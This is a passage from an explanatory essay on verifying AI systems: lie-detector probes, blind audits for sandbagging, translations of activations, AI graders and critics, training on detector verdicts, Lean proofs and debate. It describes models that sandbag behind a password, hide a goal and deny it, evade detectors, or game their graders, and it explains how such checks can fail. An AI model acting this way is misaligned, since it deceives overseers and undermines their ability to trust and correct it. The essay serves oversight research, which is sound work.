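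The area under the curve was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, well above Cooney and colleagues' results, although the two teams selected and scored the answers differently. But a much simpler method, asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", did about as well. Its median was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

The failures are harder to interpret. On one model, trained to do badly at maths in English, the probe scored only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has this habit when asked about it, so its denial would not be a lie. The score rose to 0.93 after they put an example of the habit into the conversation, which supports their explanation. But Cooney and colleagues had found that such models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions. Both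 findings could be right if the belief is active only while the model does maths. But without independent evidence about the belief, every failure of the probe could be explained away as a wrong label, as in the experimenter's regress.

Another model promoted a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers and behaved normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, but 2% of the same denials to free users. Perhaps the model did not believe it had the goal when talking to free users. An auditor who happened to use a free account would still have received a clean result for a model with a hidden goal.

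### A blind audit

In these experiments, the people testing the detector knew what the models were hiding, an advantage that a blind audit removes. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team trained some models to sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability, and a blue team had to identify them. The sandbagging models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless the prompt contained a password.

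The red team won because the blue team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the normal ones. Some methods worked better when the researchers reanalysed the models after learning the answers. The researchers warn that this is not strong evidence that they would have succeeded with those methods in the blind audit.

The audit had ten models and one blue team, too few to estimate error rates. Even a perfect score would have been compatible with an error rate of about 26%. The same team cannot repeat the exercise because it now knows the answers.

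Blind audits partly answer Smith and colleagues' objection. They test whether investigators can find a behaviour that someone has definitely planted, and a failure is informative whatever the model believes. It would be harder to conclude from a success that investigators can detect deception. Cooney and colleagues report that the red team said its models probably did not think of themselves as sandbagging, so the blue team was looking for a trained response to a password. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether tools that help investigators find planted behaviours will help as much with behaviours that arise naturally.

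Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for lie detectors. An investigator can benefit from combining a moderately accurate detector with other evidence, even if the detector responds to misbehaviour in general. Supporting a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a harmful goal" requires far more. They consider the first use plausible but the second far from achievable.

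### Translating activations into text

A probe gives a numerical answer to one question. Other methods translate activations into words, which could reveal problems that nobody thought to train a probe for. The Jacobian lens measures how small changes in a layer's activations affect the model's later output, averages this over many positions in text, and uses the result to turn activations into a list of words. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved version that groups similar activations, calculates a separate average for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. Activation oracles are language models used to answer questions about another model's activations.

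Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that can help within 18 months. He explains that as models write down less of their reasoning, people may catch fewer problems by reading what they write. This makes it more urgent to improve, test and use monitors that inspect activations directly. Investigations of misbehaviour also often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

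It is hard to tell whether a translation of a model's activations is faithful. A language model can write a plausible account of almost anything, so fluency is no evidence that a translation is accurate. Researchers can start with cases where they know what the model must have worked out. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas will probably identify Texas on the way to Austin, so "Texas" should appear in the translation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that their improved lens finds such intermediate steps more reliably, though they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. They also filter out spurious words, which makes the translations cleaner but could also remove words that reflect a real thought but look out of place.

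Researchers can also test a translation by changing the activations. When Goel and colleagues suppressed the refusal feature, Claude's correct answers returned. If a translation describes a model as thinking about refusing, but removing that thought doesn't change the model's behaviour, the translation probably doesn't identify the cause of that behaviour.

A third check is whether the translation helps people predict what the model will do. *Would this change your answer?* compares predictions made with an interpretability tool to predictions made without it. Suppose a translation suggests that a model recommended a low salary because the applicant was a woman. A tester can change the applicant's gender and nothing else. If the recommendation stays low, the translation was wrong or incomplete. The comparison without the tool matters because a good guesser might have predicted the result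 from the conversation alone.

These checks can catch many bad translations, but they work best for facts and causes that people can vary, and are much weaker for intentions. Even a faithful translation that reads "I am hiding this from the user" could come from a model playing a character, so the labelling problem arises here too. A translation with no suspicious words is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the method misses thoughts that are there.

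### How deception detectors compare

Deception detectors share some weaknesses with watermark checks and media classifiers, but their users have fewer ways to check them. The AI system being tested also produces the material that the detector judges. A capable system that recognises a test could make its lies easy to detect during the test and hide them better in real use. Cooney and colleagues say nobody has directly studied this possibility for lie detectors. Developers could also cause the same problem unintentionally by training a model on a detector's verdicts.

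| | Watermark checks | Media classifiers | Deception detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the score's behaviour on clean cases known? | Yes, if the scheme has a reliable formula; otherwise only for material like the calibration sample | Only for material like the test sample | For everyday answers, but much less for honest answers from a model with a reason to lie |
| Can testers make known-answer cases? | Yes, with access to the marking program | Yes, from old human work and newly generated items | They can plant behaviours and falsehoods, but often cannot confirm belief or intent |
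| Can the item's author adapt? | Yes, by paraphrasing, using an unmarked model or forging a mark | Yes, by imitating human work or rewriting the output | Possibly, if the model recognises tests or its training rewards evading the detector |

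## Relying on machine verdicts about work beyond human judgment

An AI system can produce a faulty proof or a program with a bug without deceiving anyone. Companies use AI graders and critics to find such faults. A grader scores a piece of work or picks the better of two, while a critic lists the faults it finds. Both are detectors, and the hidden property they are meant to detect is a flaw in the work.

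Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a future in which models write millions of lines of code that people cannot parse. People may also have more work to check than they have time for. Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times November's total, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only about 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3).

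Naito would rather cap the number of submissions than use an AI checker, because the checker would need checking too. This problem does not arise with work that a mechanical test can verify. People who use an AI checker for any other work have to measure its errors.

### Graders and critics

A grader is usually a language model with instructions, so features unrelated to quality can affect its verdict. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between two research proposals and found that swapping the order could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging over both orders removes the direct effect, but the models most sensitive to order tended to be less accurate even after averaging.

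A grader that rewards good presentation could also overrate AI-written research proposals. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared such proposals with published papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

The no-knowledge alarm can catch some bad graders. Corrada-Emmanuel applied it to 25 comparisons of chatbot answers. A panel of researchers called ten of them ties, but GPT-4 called only three. These totals alone proved that at least one judge was right less than half the time on some label. Other experts' judgments suggested that GPT-4 recognised only about 14% of the ties, so the alarm was correct, but it did not show how far below half GPT-4's accuracy was.

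A model that criticises work can be easier to check than one that grades it. If the model claims that a program crashes when the user enters a negative number, a person can enter one and see whether it does. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. They paid people to insert bugs into programs and describe them, so that there were known bugs to check the model's critiques against. On mistakes that occurred naturally in a chatbot's code, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

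The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. That fits Fok and Weld's argument that help improves decisions when people can verify it. However, when a critic finds nothing, people have nothing to verify and must rely on its detection rate.

### When the answer key is expert opinion

Inserted bugs do not help much with research proposals, whose value may stay unclear for years. Baig and colleagues used expert opinion as the answer key instead. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. The ten researchers who took part had between six months and four years of experience in the field.

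The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of someone from the other discussion pair. Guessing would give 50%.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by tossing coins. Baig and colleagues say agreement rose to 68% because of discussion combined with a filter for strong confidence. How much the discussion contributed is uncertain, because the two figures for strong confidence come from only 76 and 65 comparisons, and the difference between them could be chance.

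To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs where a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

These labels must contain errors. Suppose each pair has a correct answer, and the label and a second researcher are each right with probability q, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

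agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 77% gives q = 87%, so a perfect judge would score only 87% on the benchmark. If the researchers share a mistaken belief about what makes a good proposal, the labels are less accurate than this, and the agreement rate would not reveal it.

The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. Under the same assumptions, it would have picked the better proposal about 64% of the time. But even this result may be luck, because someone guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% in nearly half of such tests. The lowest score was about 41%, which is also consistent with guessing.

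Some of the models' mistakes arose because they often judged proposals by how well they answered the original question. Both the models and the researchers had been instructed not to focus on this. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. If that figure comes from the same runs as the 60%, Fable 5 was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

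Readers of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had discussed their answers while the models had not. One reader estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 had used few tokens and no web search. An author replied by suggesting a narrower conclusion, that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their answers. The results support this conclusion better than a general claim about human and machine judgment.

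Other benchmarks use different answer keys. *TastyBench* uses how quickly a paper gathers citations, which its authors suspect is a flawed measure of quality. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive most of their labels for 1,099 real proposals from peer reviews. *TasteVal* (2026) measures AI systems' taste in experiments against that of human experts.

Models may be poor at judging proposals, or the TASTE labels may be too noisy and the pairs too few to reveal their ability. Either way, a laboratory has no good evidence yet that a model can choose between its safety proposals. Training models on expert opinions could also teach them the experts' habits. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of earlier preferences, the models often just checked which techniques a particular researcher liked.

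### Sandwiching

Experts provide a better answer key for tasks they can do reliably. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed using such tasks to practice supervising more capable systems. The method, called sandwiching, needs a model that is better at a task than some people but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get correct answers with the model's help, and the experts, who take no part until then, grade the result.

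People without medical training could use a chatbot and a critic model to decide whether treatment plans contain errors. Specialists would then mark their decisions, which would give a detection rate and a false positive rate for the people and programs together. The specialists would also show whether good arguments or merely fluent ones had persuaded the non-experts.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Non-experts who answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable language model did substantially better than either the model alone or people without it. Multiple-choice questions are convenient because the answers are already known, but answering them is very different from judging a thousand-page proof.

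Experts still outperform models at some kinds of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. Staff there could still serve as the experts in a sandwiching experiment, checking the answers that non-experts reach with a model's help.

Once no expert is better than the system, nobody can grade the result in this way. For some problems, researchers can still start from a known answer and build the problem around it. They can multiply two enormous prime numbers and ask a system to recover them, which no person could do. They can also plant a subtle error in a proof that a program has verified. But few real tasks can be built from a known answer, and a planted error may be easier or harder to find than a natural one.

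Another option is to use a weaker supervisor instead of a harder task. In weak-to-strong supervision, a small model stands in for people and supervises a larger one, while the researchers know the right answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability. With their best method, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far better than its supervisor. This result may not extend to people supervising a superhuman system, since a small model's mistakes may differ from people's.

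Researchers can at least measure how fast supervision deteriorates as the gap in ability between supervisor and supervised system widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) did this with language models in four games. It measured the gap in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings, on which a player 400 points behind expects to score about 9%. At that gap, supervision succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game, but only 13.5% in a game of hidden roles, 10.0% in finding backdoors in code and 9.4% in a strategy game. Error rates measured at a small gap would therefore be badly wrong for a large one.

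### When rejected work comes back

Suppose a sandwiching test finds that a grader catches 90% of flawed work and wrongly rejects 5% of sound work. If 10% of 10,000 programs are flawed, the grader accepts 100 flawed programs and 8,550 sound ones, so 1.2% of the accepted programs are flawed.

Now suppose the system that wrote the programs can submit each one up to five times, and the grader's verdicts are independent. A flawed program has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of being accepted at least once. Almost every sound program is accepted too, and 4.4% of the accepted programs are flawed, even though the grader is as accurate as before.

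| Accepted on attempt | Flawed programs | Sound programs | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8,550 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 90 | 428 | 17% |
| 3 | 81 | 21 | 79% |
| 4 | 73 | 1 | 99% |
| 5 | 66 | 0 | over 99% |

A program that passes on its third attempt is probably flawed, even though its verdict looks the same as one on a first attempt. A company should therefore keep the history of every submission and count earlier rejections as evidence of a flaw. If it accepted only programs that passed on the first attempt, it would reject 450 sound programs, which people could review separately.

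Verdicts on an unchanged program would not be independent. If a grader always gives the same program the same verdict, resubmitting it achieves nothing. But an AI system can rename variables, rewrite comments or rearrange the code without removing the flaw, and each version gives the grader another chance to err. If the system fixes the flaw between attempts, resubmission is useful and the table is too pessimistic. To find out which is happening, testers can closely examine programs that passed on later attempts, or submit programs with planted flaws and revise them the way the system usually does.

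The same problem arises without any formal resubmission. A company might generate 100 answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score. That answer could be the best one or the one whose flaws the grader misjudges most. The company can't tell which from error rates measured on ordinary answers, so it has to measure the grader's error rate on the winning answers.

### Training on the verdicts

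Unlike selection, training changes what the system produces next time. If a developer rewards a model whenever a detector accepts its answer, the model can earn more reward by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that the detector misses.

The developer cannot use the rejection rate to tell these apart. In the example above, the grader initially rejects 13.5% of all programs. Suppose this falls to 7.5% after training. The table gives two possible explanations, assuming the grader still wrongly rejects 5% of sound programs.

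| | Before training | Model makes fewer mistakes | Model's mistakes are harder to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that are flawed | 10% | 2.9% | 10% |
| Flawed programs that the grader catches | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Programs that the grader rejects | 13.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Accepted programs that are flawed | 1.2% | 0.3% | 7.6% |

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector's verdicts to help decide which of two answers a model should learn to prefer. They found that this training can make the model honest or teach it to evade the detector. They could tell which had happened because they had built the dataset from pairs of truthful and deceptive answers.

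Models tended to become honest when the detector caught a high enough share of lies, when training kept them close to their original behaviour, or when they learned from a fixed set of answers. They were more likely to evade the detector when it missed too many lies and they tried out many answers of their own during training. A plausible reason is that a model that tries out its own answers can stumble on lies that earn a reward, while a fixed set contains few examples of them.

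A detector's accuracy before training is therefore not enough to decide whether to train on it. The lies Cundy and Gleave studied were also fairly simple and clearly labelled. A developer would find it much harder to tell which outcome had occurred with strategic deception, where labels are unreliable.

Some recent models reason openly about how they will be graded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on this behavior, which the company calls verbalized metagaming. The reasoning alone does not prove that a model is exploiting its grader, since a model can think about grading and still do good work. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, does aim at the grader. He writes that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what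 the user wanted. This is one user's impression, and he did not measure it.

Developers can keep a second detector and a set of cases with known answers out of training and use them only to check the trained model. The check becomes less reliable each time developers act on its results. If they train 20 versions of a model and release the one that does best on the second detector, they have selected for evading that detector too. The second detector also has to make different errors from the first, or a model that has learned to evade the first will evade the second as well.

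### Proofs that a small program can check

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof that nobody has read, so people who could never follow the proof can still have good reason to believe the theorem. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. In November 2026, Mowshowitz mentioned in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* a newly announced Lean proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

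Lean translates a proof into elementary logical steps, regardless of how an AI system found it, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. The kernel is short enough for experts to inspect. The AI system and the rest of Lean can have many bugs without letting a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks their final output. Programmers have also written independent checkers in other programming languages, so users can check the same proof with several of them.

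When a grader accepts a proof, the evidence is the grader's own judgment, as is usual with a detector, and its error rate depends on the kind of proof. A proof assistant's kernel applies fixed rules to evidence that comes with the work, so the reasons for trusting it are the same for an easy proof and an extremely hard one. Submitting a false proof repeatedly will not get it accepted unless the kernel has a bug. An AI system that searches for anything the kernel will accept might find such a bug, which is a reason to use more than one checker.

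People still have to check what has been proved. Lean's mathematical library states the Riemann hypothesis in a line or two: every zero of a certain function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. Someone checking a proof has to confirm that it ends in this statement and that the library defines the function correctly. They also have to have Lean list the proof's assumptions, because an assumption that restates the theorem or a placeholder for a missing step would make the proof worthless.

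Formal statements need careful reading. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, which cannot be negative, and 1/0 equals 0 by convention. If an author overlooks these conventions, the statement may not mean what they intended. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved in Lean a version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was valid, but that version turned out to be easier than the question mathematicians had considered difficult.

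Software has the same weakness. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list and requires a proof that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The company also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. These two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody knows how to write down everything people want from a medical adviser or a piece of safety research.

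### Debate and splitting up the work

Researchers have looked for other ways to reduce a large question to small ones that people can check when they cannot formalise the work. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed one in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a person judges who wins. If one side gives a long argument, the other names the step it considers false. The first side then defends that step with smaller steps, and the debate continues until they dispute something the judge can check.

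This could save a lot of work. If each round halves the part of the argument in dispute, ten rounds reduce 1,000 steps to one. The judge relies on the opponent to pick the right step, hoping that finding a flaw is easier than hiding one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had something to check. The debaters had more information than the judges but not necessarily more ability, so the result may not carry over to arguments that the judges cannot understand.

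Real disputes can seldom be settled by consulting a text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about Covid-19. Their accuracy was about 10% higher when two AI advisers argued opposite sides than when a single adviser argued for one side. But in Engels and colleagues' games, supervision by debate failed nearly half the time at a gap of 400 points, although it did much better than the other three methods.

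A dishonest debater can also give what researchers call an obfuscated argument, one so long and tangled that the honest debater knows it must contain a mistake but cannot find it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose that one system split a claim into smaller claims and the other estimate how likely each is to be true. The second system only has to give estimates that the first cannot show to be wrong, even if it cannot find the mistake. They prove that an honest debater can win under certain conditions, one of which is that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. The proof concerns idealised systems and judges, and does not establish how often real arguments meet this condition.

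Baig and colleagues' 2026 study suggests which disputes debate can settle. They recorded researchers' conversations and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases someone had misread a proposal, and in 9% someone did not know about earlier work. An opponent can correct such mistakes by pointing to a sentence or a paper. But 23% came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, and someone may have to run the experiment to settle those. Different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count caused 21%, and there may be no fact that can resolve them.

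A company can also split a task into parts without a debate and have people or programs check each part. Each part is easier to judge, but small error rates add up, as with repeated watermark checks. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps has a 63% chance of rejecting at least one step in a sound 100-step argument. The reviewer can re-examine rejected steps, but accepting those that pass on a second or third attempt lets more flawed steps through, as with resubmitted programs.

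Checking each part separately can also miss a flaw in how the parts fit together. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program reported the effect of the thrusters in imperial units and another expected metric units. Each program could have passed a review of its calculations alone. Lean's kernel checks that every step in a proof supplies exactly what the next one needs. But when people split up a research project or a legal argument, someone has to check the connections between the parts, and that can take as much understanding as judging the whole.
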